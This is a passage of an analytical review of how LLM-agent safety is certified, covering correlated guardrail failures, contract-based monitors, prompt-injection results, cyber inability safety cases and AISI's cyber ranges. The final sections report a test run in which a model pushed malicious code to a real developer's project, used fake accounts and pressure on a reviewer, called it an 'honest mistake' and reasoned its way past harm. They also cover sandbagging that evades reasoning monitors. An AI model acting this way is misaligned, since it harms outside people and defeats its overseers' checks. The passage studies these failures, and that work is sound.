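So without evidence about overlap, the only defensible claim for a set of redundant barriers is the claim for the best one alone. Even a small overlap can greatly increase the combined miss rate. Suppose 1 percent of attacks use a trick that defeats every filter, and the rest of each filter's 10 percent miss rate is independent of the others. The three filters then miss about 1.07 percent together, over ten times the figure for full independence. Nearly all of that comes from the shared trick, so adding a fourth filter with the same weakness would barely help. Engineers check whether two backup pumps share a power supply to guard against this kind of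 common-cause failure.

Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how often language-model agents fail together. In a test with 18,000 missions, one agent handed work to another, and fixed rules, not a model, determined whether each agent had met its contract. When both agents ran the same small Mistral model, both failed on 90 percent of the missions on which either failed. Some of this overlap could come from the handoff, since the second agent works with what the first passes on. But giving the second agent a different model reduced the overlap significantly, both in this arrangement and in two others. Choosing that different model from another company made no significant further difference.

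Another example in the paper is a two-out-of-three vote among agents that each succeed 61 percent of the time. A single agent fails 39 percent of the time. The vote would fail about 34 percent of the time if the agents failed independently, but about 37 percent if their failures overlapped as much as in the experiment, so most of the benefit disappears.

The refund agent also has a redundant pair: a hidden instruction does harm only if the vendor's filter misses it and the model then obeys it. If the filter misses 5 percent of such instructions, the model obeys 5 percent, and the two failures are independent, a shop facing four attacks a month should expect about one success every eight years. If the filter misses exactly the texts that fool the model, the shop should expect two or three a year. Building the filter on the same base model makes this worse case more likely, and neither contract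 would reveal that the vendor had done so.

The claim about conservative bounds therefore holds for the three layers as drawn, because each guards against a different kind of failure, but it should not be extended to safeguards in general. Even the care robot has some redundancy, since more than one layer can declare a room off limits. An appendix to the paper also warns that true risk rises as layers fail together more often. This seems to conflict with the main text, but the two are consistent if a run in which every layer fails is much worse than a run with one failure, since a single probability of "safe" does not reflect how bad the failures are.

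To reduce the overlap, Bensalem and colleagues suggest basing the functional layer on a model of the robot's physics that shares nothing with the language model. They also suggest using different language models in different layers, but concede that leading models share much of their training data and would all be given the same plan.

### What stands between the bounds and a certificate

The paper describes its bounds as a target for certification and does not claim that anyone can yet certify a system with them. The most basic obstacle is estimating the probabilities. Standard statistical guarantees assume independent samples, but each step of an agent's run depends on what came before. Some methods tolerate a degree of dependence, but the paper's authors know of none that also handles several different layers and a shared model. Errors in the estimates also carry through to the combined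 result. If the estimate for the operational layer is 4 percentage points too high, the robot's final figure is nearly 4 points too high.

Collecting more data does not always correct a wrong estimate. Bhardwaj and colleagues construct two systems of three parts in which every part succeeds 60 percent of the time and every pair succeeds together 46.5 percent of the time. All three parts succeed together 39 percent of the time in the first system and 33 percent in the second. An engineer who fits a standard statistical model to the pairwise data will get the higher figure for both, and for the second system a larger sample only makes the wrong answer look more precise. Bhardwaj and colleagues instead calculate the worst case consistent with everything measured. For one four-stage pipeline, including more data on stages succeeding together raised the guaranteed minimum from 25 to 41 percent.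 If the owner can run the entire pipeline and score the result, it is better to measure success directly. For the refund agent, that means the shop should test the finished product and use the suppliers' numbers as a guide to where it might fail.

Replacing the language model is another problem. The chain of assumptions and guarantees stays the same, but Bensalem and colleagues say that engineers must estimate every probability again from new runs. An integrator who gets a new model version every few months would be re-estimating them almost continuously.

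Conditions also drift while the model stays the same. Under an ordinary contract, a small breach of the assumption cancels the whole guarantee. The three-layer proposal favours contracts in which a small breach weakens the guarantee proportionately. That requires measuring how far one behaviour is from another, which engineers can do for speeds and distances but not for the meaning of a plan. Moving a delivery from Room 12 to Room 15 changes one character in the plan but might send the robot into a clinical procedure.

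The design covers only one agent working for one person. The user layer checks that a human with the right permissions made the request, but it has no contract for messages from other agents, which could mislead the robot without containing an obviously malicious instruction. The paper proposes another layer to trace each instruction back to a verified human, and ranks this as the most important extension once the single-agent problems are solved.

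### Are three layers the necessary minimum?

The paper's boldest claim is that any adequate design must have at least three separately certified stages. It argues that permission must be settled before the robot observes the world, because physical actions are often irreversible. No one can know whether conditions are acceptable until sensor data is available, or whether the motion is safe until the robot moves. It concludes that a design with fewer stages must either skip a check or perform it without the necessary information.

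The first step is the weak one. Irreversibility is a reason to settle permission before acting, and observing usually comes before acting. A robot can read its sensors while standing still, so a single check could cover both the caregiver's permissions and the state of Room 15 before the robot moves. The exceptions are cases where observing is itself harmful, such as a camera in a bathroom or an agent opening a stranger's order. Those cases justify an early check on what the agent may observe, but they don't show that every question of permission should be settled that early.

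The argument is also hard to refute, because a single component that performs the three checks at three different times counts, under the proposal, as a three-layer architecture with hidden boundaries. It is reasonable to want those boundaries visible, since an auditor can't measure a hidden stage separately. But that supports making the stages visible more than it supports having three of them.

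The division is even less natural for software agents. The refund agent has no arm to steer, and it alternates between observing and acting throughout the session as it reads an order, decides, pays and reads again. The shop's refund policy can't be applied until the agent has seen the order.

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, another 2026 position paper, makes a rival proposal for robots. It also names three dimensions of safety (physical action, decisions in context, and conformity with human intentions and norms), but it groups the safeguards into monitoring and intervention, which suggests that the number of layers depends on how one divides the problem. It recommends designing layers together so that caution is distributed across them. This might well produce a better robot, but it would make the layers harder to certify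 separately.

Bensalem and colleagues cite a benchmark as evidence that one kind of check is not enough. None of the sixteen agents tested scored above 60 percent for safety, and scores averaged 30 percent for behaviour and 68 percent for content. They accept that this doesn't prove their structural argument. The results are also consistent with the much weaker claim that checking text alone is a poor way to make an agent safe.

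The paper argues that training safety into the model complements contracts but is unlikely to replace them, given the demands of certification. It accepts that yes-or-no guarantees are better where possible, but argues that randomness in the model and the environment rules them out for the whole system. Because three checks in sequence may be too slow for fast control, it limits the proposal to agents that have time to plan. It also concedes that a layer could be certifiably safe by blocking everything, a problem that matters a good deal in practice.

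### Agent Behavioral Contracts

*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) presents working software that implements a similar idea. A contract lists conditions that must hold at the start, rules for the agent's state and actions, and ways to recover from a breach. The agent must never break a hard rule, but it may briefly break a soft rule if it recovers. For the refund agent, the $100 limit would be a hard rule and a professional tone would be a soft one.

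An agent "(p, δ, k)-satisfies" a contract over a session if two things are true:

- with probability at least p, it breaks no hard rule at any step;
- with probability at least p, whenever the share of soft rules it meets drops below 1 − δ, the share returns to at least 1 − δ within k steps.

With p = 0.99, δ = 0.1, k = 3 and ten soft rules, the agent may break one soft rule at any time, but if it breaks two, it has three steps to recover. Here δ is the tolerated share of broken soft rules, though Bensalem and colleagues mistakenly describe it as setting a confidence level.

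The recovery window matters because sessions are long. If an agent has a 99 percent chance of complying at each step, independent of the other steps, it has only a 37 percent chance of completing 100 steps without a breach. If 95 percent of breaches are repaired within the window, the chance of completing those steps with no unrepaired breach is at least 95 percent.

Bhardwaj multiplies the success probabilities of agents in a chain and warns that the product becomes optimistic when the agents share a model. In the sequel, Bhardwaj and colleagues correct this by proving that when two agents must both succeed, the true probability is the product plus the covariance of their successes. The product is therefore too low when failures tend to coincide. The warning applies instead to redundant agents, where only one needs to succeed.

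The main experiment tested seven models as financial advisers in 420 sessions. Half had a monitor, a chance to correct soft violations, and the contract's rules in the instructions. The other half had only the task and its context. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, judged compliance and found 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session with contracts and 0 to 0.3 without.

The data don't support Bhardwaj's interpretation of this as a success for transparency, in which contracts reveal violations that were there all along, much as a test suite reveals bugs. The figures of 0 to 0.3 come from applying the same rules to the uncontracted sessions afterwards. If the agents in those sessions had been breaking about six rules per session unnoticed, the replay should have found those violations. Either the contract changed how the agents behaved or the evaluation treated the two groups differently.

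The results for hard rules are easier to interpret but modest. Average compliance was 97.3 percent with contracts and 96.1 percent without, and only the contracted agents had been told the rules, so the instructions alone might explain the gain. Recovery varied a lot between models. In twelve-turn sessions, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 recovered every time, Llama 3.3 70B half the time and Mistral Large 3 only 17 percent of the time. An integrator who promised recovery within k steps based on one model's results could not keep that promise after switching to another model.

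In the experiment, one safeguard also accidentally interfered with another. The default content filter on Microsoft's Azure platform blocked 40 to 60 percent of legitimate sessions because the contract's wording included terms such as "prohibited" and "violated constraints". Bhardwaj switched to a less restrictive filter and softened the wording.

### ContrAgent: contracts over tool calls

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a monitor that does not use probabilities. It sits between an agent and its tools and checks each proposed call against written rules before the tool runs. No language model takes part in the check, so the same sequence of calls always gets the same verdict. The rules use temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic, so they can refer to the agent's earlier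 actions.

One of the paper's examples is a refund contract. In the framework's vocabulary it could be written like this, with G for "always" and U for "until":

| Part of the contract | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | true | The contract applies whatever the environment does |
| Guarantee, order of steps | ¬Call(refund) U Call(approve) | An approval must occur, and no refund may come before it |
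| Guarantee, limit | G(Call(refund) → Num(refund, amount) ≤ 42) | No refund may exceed $42 |

Suppose the agent has obtained approval and proposes a refund of $50. The steps are in the right order, but the amount exceeds the limit, so the monitor blocks the call and sends the agent the reason. The monitor then removes the blocked call from its record, and the agent can try again with a smaller sum.

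A contract can also include a nontrivial assumption, such as that the approval service returns valid information. The monitor distinguishes a breach of the assumption from a breach of the guarantee, so the operator knows whether to investigate the agent's surroundings or the agent itself. It blocks the offending event in either case, which is a safe default for a system that handles money.

The online shop would set the limit at $100 and require approval only above it. It could also add a rule on the number of refunds, because the monitor can count calls. This would help stop an agent from repeatedly paying out $99. But each counter covers only one session, so a fraudster who opened 500 sessions for 500 orders would pass every check. The shop would need to keep a running total across sessions somewhere else, probably in the payment system.

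Xiao and colleagues tested live enforcement on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks with explicit procedures, in seven settings such as a bank and a library. "Success" is the share of permitted tasks the agent completed, and "safety" is the share of forbidden tasks that were stopped.

| Method, with Gemini 2.5 Flash | Success | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% |
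| Procedure in the instructions | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model checks each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

The second language model stopped almost all the forbidden tasks, but three quarters of the permitted ones also went undone, which makes it close to the certifiably safe layer that blocks everything. ContrAgent was just as safe and barely reduced task success, although the benchmark suits it because the benchmark's procedures are written as explicit conditions and thresholds that are easy to translate into rules.

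Changing the model gave a result more useful to an integrator. With a weaker version of Gemini, safety under written instructions fell from 94 to 45 percent, while ContrAgent stayed at 98 percent with the same contracts. The guarantee carried over to the new model, as expected of an enforcement claim, but the probabilities in the three-layer proposal would have to be re-estimated.

The monitor did less well against prompt injection. On recorded runs from 22 models in the AgentDojo benchmark, rules restricting the flow of untrusted data cut the attackers' success rate from 18 to 5.3 percent. A version that learned from the recorded attacks cut it to 1.7 percent, but the researchers tested it on those same attacks. Of the attacks that got past the monitor, 82 percent involved no malicious tool call. Some of these put a false statement into the agent's reply, which a check on tool calls cannot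 catch.

Xiao and colleagues also applied their contracts to finished runs, where an agent can reach the right result in the wrong way. On another customer-service benchmark, Claude 3.7, an older Anthropic model, succeeded on all four attempts at 25 to 60 percent of tasks, depending on the domain. When success also required following every procedure, the figure was zero in all three domains. A shop that checked only whether the right customers got their money would have missed these procedural failures.

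The refund contract would stop only some uses of the false delivery note. A written claim that support has approved a refund doesn't count as approval, because the monitor checks for an actual approval call. But refunds below the shop's $100 threshold need no approval, so an $80 refund obtained with the false note satisfies every rule.

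## The cyber inability template: claims about what a model cannot do

A monitor such as ContrAgent blocks only the actions that somebody thought to forbid. A well-supported inability claim would make some rules unnecessary, because a model that cannot break into a computer network needs no rule against it. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out the first detailed argument of this kind, for cyberattacks. Earlier papers had named inability as one possible line of argument or sketched parts of it. The template starts with a claim about risk and works down to individual test scores. It counts a system as unable to do something only if the system could not do it even without safeguards.

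Goemans and colleagues chose inability because it is the simplest argument for safety. Developers were also already relying on it, often without stating it, when they released models that had scored low on tests of dangerous skills.

### From a risk to a test score

The template starts with the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues leave "unacceptable" to judgement because they think nobody can yet reliably connect test scores to a numerical risk. They divide attacks into conventional ones, which developers can list and test for, and novel ones, which developers can't. The developer makes no inability argument for novel attacks, but promises to watch for them after release, revise the safety case if they appear and take the model offline in an emergency.

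For conventional attacks, the developer writes risk models, each with an attacker, a type of attack and a target. In the worked example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to test at least the "easiest" risk models, which need the least skill, on the reasoning that a model that can't help with these probably can't help with harder ones. That reasoning works better for people than for models, whose abilities are uneven. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated office network but got stuck on the ordinary computing parts of a 7-step attack on a simulated industrial plant.

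The next step replaces each risk model with proxy tasks, which are exercises that evaluators can run and score. The template uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must find text hidden in a target system. To set the pass mark, evaluators measure how well a non-expert and a "cybersecurity apprentice", a more skilled attacker, do with only internet search. The claim holds if the model does not lift the non-expert to the apprentice's level. Goemans and colleagues warn that volunteers in a study may be less determined than real attackers, and that a company that wants to release its model has a reason to pick tasks the model does badly on.

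Evaluators can then run the tasks with the model working alone as an agent, with a person giving the agent some help, or with people using the model through a chat window. A skilled attacker might build an agent that does better than the attacker could by chatting with the model, so a low score in one arrangement is weak evidence that the model would score low in the others.

The last step is the claim that elicitation was strong enough. A model's failure supports an inability claim only if the evaluators tried hard to make it succeed, though a single success refutes the claim regardless of their effort. For the most capable attackers, under the template, evaluators should improve the prompts, add tools and scaffolds, fine-tune the model, and continue until further work brings little gain. They also have to rule out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms.

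In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought current models were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that GPT-6 Astra could underperform in evaluations without detection when testers pushed it to evade the monitors that read its reasoning. This doesn't show that Astra does so unprompted, and OpenAI found it less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. But evaluators can no longer treat innocent-looking reasoning as good evidence that a low score is genuine. The template relies mainly on fine-tuning to bring out hidden skills, and Goemans and colleagues concede that this can fail too.

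### What the next module has to accept

Anyone who relies on an inability claim also takes on the test conditions as assumptions. These assumptions include the tools and scaffold the evaluators used, the inference budget (how much computing the model could use on each attempt), the expertise of the people involved, and the margin the evaluators left for better tools and methods.

This matters to the online shop even though its refund agent has nothing to do with hacking, because the contractor's $100 limit is software. If a planted instruction hijacks the agent, the limit holds only as long as the model can't find a way around that software.

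In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson and colleagues compared tools, scaffolds and prompting methods by how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. Their work implies that a model's capabilities aren't settled when training ends, because anyone with access can add to them afterwards.

A larger inference budget can have a similar effect without retraining. Developers count this budget in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), models got further into a simulated attack as their budgets grew. Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected more progress beyond it. A claim based on runs of 10 million tokens would therefore not cover an attacker who could pay for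 100 million.

Refusals can also hide ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which models find mistakes in laboratory procedures. Astra scored 48 percent, or 63 percent after adjusting for the questions it refused. An inability claim has to use the higher figure, because the 15-point difference comes from refusals rather than a lack of ability.

Providers don't control the scaffolds that attackers choose. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen attackers combine ready-made agent software with cheap open models. The agency says these tools let a typical attacker work faster, at larger scale and at lower cost, but add no new capability. The template does little to address these gains because it focuses on whether the model raises an attacker's skill. Goemans and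 colleagues list larger and more frequent attacks as a subject for later work.

### AISI's cyber ranges in 2026

Capture-the-flag challenges soon became a poor measure of cyber ability. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that they are too simple and unrealistic for testing advanced systems and rarely represent defenders' monitoring. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker must complete many steps in sequence. The table lists results that AISI reported for three of these ranges between April and December 2026.

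| Reported in 2026 | Range | Model | Completed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones: small, weakly defended company network | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| End of April | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| April | Cooling Tower: industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview | None |
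| May | Cooling Tower | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy: hardened company network | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI estimated that The Last Ones would take a human about 20 hours. It had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI said in April that it couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

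Results on Cooling Tower show how quickly an inability claim can become outdated. No model could complete the range when AISI reported on GPT-5.5, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Digital Today dates that report to 30 April. By mid-May the newer Mythos had completed the range in three of ten attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Anyone who wrote "no current model can attack an industrial plant" into a safety case at the end of April would have had to withdraw it about two weeks later. The evidence for that claim was weak even in April, because the first Mythos never reached the industrial equipment.

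Zero Energy was meant to be much harder. It has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI spent five months building it, and its chief executive wrote in a post that AISI had expected it to hold out for a lot longer (quoted in Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

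In the December test, AISI switched off the models' safeguards, which is the correct condition for testing an inability claim but seriously limits what the results show about what the public could do with the models. The other limitations listed in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) made the network easier to attack than a real one might be. Each computer had automated protection, but no people or AI systems responded to the intrusion. AISI had turned off some Windows security features for technical reasons, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than it had intended. The results therefore refute the claim that these models can't take over a hardened network unaided, if nobody is defending it and they start with that extra access. They don't show what would happen against an alert security team. However, AISI thinks that a better scaffold, a larger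 budget or human guidance could improve the models' results.

### What the "Critical" rating does to the argument

OpenAI's policy has a "Critical" level for cyber capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world critical systems without human help. A model also reaches it if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. In September, GPT-6 Astra became the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, and OpenAI later gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating. AISI said its December results supported both ratings.

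The template's argument no longer works for these two models, because the provider itself now says they have the ability that the template tries to rule out. The developer has to switch to one of the other arguments that Goemans and colleagues mention, either that safeguards stop the harm or that the model reliably refrains from causing it. OpenAI uses both. It reports that Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests in a set of attempts to get round its cyber restrictions, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it adds filters and monitors to catch more.

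With a true inability claim, the shop integrating the model wouldn't have to worry about whether the provider's filters were working on a given day. Without one, it has to worry about both the filters and whether its own software could withstand the model it is renting. The second concern is practical, since agents in one OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face.

The template's proxy tasks are also out of date. OpenAI has retired its internal capture-the-flag test because recent models score too high for it to distinguish between them. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, on a harder set of 226 challenges, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 and GPT-6 Astra solved 86. An integrator whose safety case cited the older model's score would have had to redo the case after one upgrade.

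An inability claim lasts longer for a fixed version of a model than for a product that follows every upgrade. GPT-5.6 Sol did not become more capable when OpenAI released Astra, and it can improve only through better tools, larger budgets or further training. For the upgraded product, how long the claim lasts depends on how fast the whole field advances. AISI said in the spring that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete alone was doubling in months. If the doubling time were five months, for example, and today's model could handle tasks a quarter as long as the dangerous one, the margin would last about ten months.

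### The claim as a contract

Suppose the provider offers the shop an older model and says it "cannot break into a company network". Nobody could check that claim or know when to stop believing it. A usable version might look like the one below, which uses invented numbers.

| Entry | What the provider writes | Can the shop check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Working alone with its safeguards off, the model takes over a specified test network in fewer than 1% of attempts | Only by repeating the test |
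| Assumptions | No further training; only the listed tools and scaffold; at most 100 million tokens per attempt; no expert guiding the model | Yes for its own agent, no for other people's use of the model |
| Confidence | No success in 300 attempts; an outside evaluator reviewed the elicitation and read the transcripts | No, it has to trust the evaluator |
| Validity conditions | This model version, for six months, while no public scaffold doubles its score on a named benchmark | Version and date, yes; scaffolds, partly |
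| Withdrawal | The claim lapses after one confirmed takeover under these conditions, or once the model completes a quarter of the steps on average | Only if the provider reports it |
| Notice | The provider tells customers within a day of withdrawal, and 30 days before changing the version | Yes, but only afterwards |

A short run of failures is weak evidence that a model cannot do a task. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that succeeds one time in 20 will fail ten attempts in a row about 60 percent of the time, yet an attacker who makes 20 attempts has a 64 percent chance of at least one success. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, ten straight failures rule out only success rates above about 26 percent, and ruling out rates above 1 percent takes about 300 straight failures. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost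 on Zero Energy was $168 a run, so 300 runs at that price would cost about $50,000. A large provider could easily afford that, but most integrators could not.

The withdrawal entry uses partial progress because full success would come too late to serve as a warning. In AISI's April test, Claude Opus 4.6 never completed The Last Ones, but it got through 16 of the 32 steps on average. Reporting only that it failed every time would have hidden how little margin was left.

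Goemans and colleagues already ask developers for written procedures for revising the safety case and for taking the model offline. They doubt these procedures will always work, since a company loses money by withdrawing a product and nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded copies. Their template also doesn't require developers to tell integrators when the claim no longer holds, though integrators may have switched off a protection because of it. Until the provider restores the claim, the shop could pause payments or go back to approving every refund by hand.

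If the shop uses the claim only for its own agent, it can check parts of this contract, because the contractor knows which tools are connected and can cap the budget. The shop can't verify that the evaluators tried hard enough or that no criminal group has a better scaffold. The provider's claim about misuse by the general public depends on both, but the shop doesn't need that claim to decide whether its refund limit will hold. It does need to make sure that the test covered its own scaffold, which may be better than the one the evaluators used.

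### Which inability claims remain defensible

Providers can no longer defensibly claim that their strongest models cannot help a non-expert with a cyberattack. It may be true that these models cannot defeat a network with an active security team, but AISI's tests don't support that claim because no such team took part. A provider who wants to make it would have to test the model against a network with an active security team.

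OpenAI still reports inability results in biology. Its system card includes four tests of advanced biological prediction that OpenAI uses as proxies for the highest level of dangerous capability, and Astra falls below the threshold on all four. On three of them, OpenAI also tested a version of the model without the usual refusals, which also fell short. On the fourth, where the threshold is 0.600, Astra scored 0.528, almost exactly the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, so the jump in cyber skills did not carry over to that task.

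These results support narrow claims about particular tasks. OpenAI calls its thresholds preliminary and expects to change them. It has also dropped an earlier test in which the model had to pick the one working protein design out of five. Astra scored zero on that test and its predecessor scored 7.6 percent. Random guessing should score higher, so the results probably reflect how the models answered more than what they knew. On laboratory troubleshooting, which is an easier task, Astra is well above OpenAI's threshold of 36.4 percent, which represents strong performance by human experts. A provider could defend the claim that the model "scores below 0.60 on this prediction task, with refusals removed", but not the claim that it "cannot help with dangerous biology".

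The safest inability claims in late 2026 concern older or smaller models, at a fixed version and with a short list of tools. An integrator can choose such a model because reading e-mails and approving refunds doesn't require the ability to break into networks. But older models are easier to fool. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.79 percent of instructions planted in outside material, up from 96.23 percent, so about one eighteenth as many got through. An attacker would hijack the refund agent more often if it ran on the older model, but could do less with it.

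## Good behaviour in tests that did not carry over to agents: two cases from 2026

Inability claims and enforced rules leave much of the refund agent's ordinary work uncovered, so the shop also depends on how the model tends to behave. A behavioural claim such as "the model doesn't deceive people" or "the model stays within its instructions" is attractive because it could replace hundreds of rules.

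To support such claims, providers and outside evaluators usually run the model through test conversations or simulated jobs, count the bad actions and compare the count with another model's. For example, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed research sabotage in four models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) combines such evidence with experience of earlier models to argue that the expected harm from known misalignment (behaviour that departs from what the developer intended) is low.

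Before releasing Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic described it as "roughly comparable" to Claude Opus 4.8 in behavioural tests. Anthropic also reported that the new model had achieved the best result yet on an outside benchmark for prompt injection. An integrator could reasonably have concluded that replacing Opus 4.8 with Mythos 5 was safe.

### An attack on a real software project

In July 2026, AISI tested seven models in 122 runs of capture-the-flag challenges on simulated networks. In ten of those runs, a model acted against real people or organisations on the internet. Nine of the ten were among Mythos 5's 43 runs.

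XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the worst run. After trying the permitted methods and failing, Mythos 5 inferred that the target network downloaded software from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It searched there for a related project and picked one belonging to a real developer with no connection to the test. It bypassed GitHub's sign-up checks, submitted a change containing malicious code, and used e-mails and fake accounts to press for approval. When an outside programmer warned that the code was malicious, the model called the problem an "honest mistake" and tried to put the code back. It stopped only when it reached its token limit. Nobody approved the change, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm.

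The test conditions were unusually permissive, so some of the fault lies in the deployment context. AISI had deliberately connected the models to the internet and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI had not told the models to stay off the internet. Some challenges also mistakenly put the intended solution out of bounds, and Mythos 5 attacked the forbidden route in seven of ten such runs. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes AISI as accepting that its design choices partly "enabled the behaviour".

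Anthropic still treated the run as a failure of the model. Its *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The company rated it about as serious as an earlier incident in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python code, though it thought the model had strayed somewhat less from its task this time because it began with permitted methods. After the summer's incident disclosures, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 also raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic deserves credit for weakening a published claim, but an integrator can't do much with a change in a verbal rating.

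The pressure on the reviewer is the most worrying part for the shop. Under the refund contracts, an employee decides every refund above $100. A model that sends misleading messages to get approval weakens that check without breaking any rule in the tool loop. The risk is probably much lower for refunds, because handling them is much easier than breaking into a network and the agent has less reason to look for a way round obstacles. But AISI tested only cyber challenges, so its results don't show how often this would happen with refunds.

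### Asking the model and watching it act

To find out why the attack happened, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the run from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. An agent on a long job eventually produces more text than its model can read at once, so the scaffold replaces the record with a summary from which the model continues. The researchers edited this summary, first removing misleading words such as "persona" and then adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the developer was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet connection was real.

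They used each edited summary in two ways. In some trials, the model carried on with the task for up to 50 turns while a simulator without internet access generated its tools' responses. In others, they asked the model directly whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was in scope. This is close to a controlled comparison of the same model as a chatbot and as an agent, because it has the same information in both.

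With about four pieces of added information, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would do harm and was out of scope. As an agent given all 16 pieces, it still continued the attack in all 25 trials, which implies a true rate of at least 89 percent at 95 percent confidence. When the researchers also added a section saying "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 trials. The explicit prohibition worked far better than facts from which the model should have drawn the same conclusion. This is a good reason for the shop to spell out its prohibitions, but not to rely on them, since the model still attacked in 12 percent of trials.

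Six of the seven models in the main comparison, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, often attacked in circumstances where they said an attack would harm real people. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depends on the question they were asked. When the question was only whether the developer was real, the gap was clear in just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5).

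The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agent. It starts with an attack already under way, gives the agent 50 turns in which it could do something wrong instead of one answer, and counts preparing an attack as continuing it. These choices probably raise the attack rates, but they don't explain why the added information changed Mythos 5's answers and not its actions. An integrator who asks a model what it would do therefore gets weak evidence of how it will act.

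Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for treating the developer as simulated. It often cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file. It also cited the system clock, which showed 2026, the correct year. Every clearly invalid argument that the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training had rewarded finishing the task, though they lacked the information about training to confirm it.

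This makes monitoring harder. In a separate incident, Anthropic's monitor for reviewing finished runs would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct, because the model had described its actions as acceptable in its reasoning. If the shop's monitor relies on the agent's explanations, one bad argument can mislead both, and redundant barriers give less protection when they can fail for the same reason.

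### Newer models, and tests that models recognise

To check whether the incident was a fluke, the same researchers built 100 simulated cyber challenges and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
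| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic had found Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 roughly comparable, but they are far apart here. The true difference may be smaller, because Opus 4.8 ran out of room for its reasoning in 153 of its 200 runs. Even so, an integrator who had relied on the earlier comparison to switch models would have had no warning of such a gap.

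GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but the last column shows that GPT-5.5 mainly cited obstacles, such as a route it couldn't use. In the replays, which began after Mythos 5 had overcome such obstacles, GPT-5.5 often continued the attack. Its zero therefore partly reflects inability rather than good behaviour, and its rate could rise if someone gave it an e-mail account.

Anthropic's later models did much better, and they also identified the exercise as an alignment test more often. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 percent of its runs. Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models were careful because they recognised the test. Both explanations could be true, and the published rates are not enough to tell them apart.

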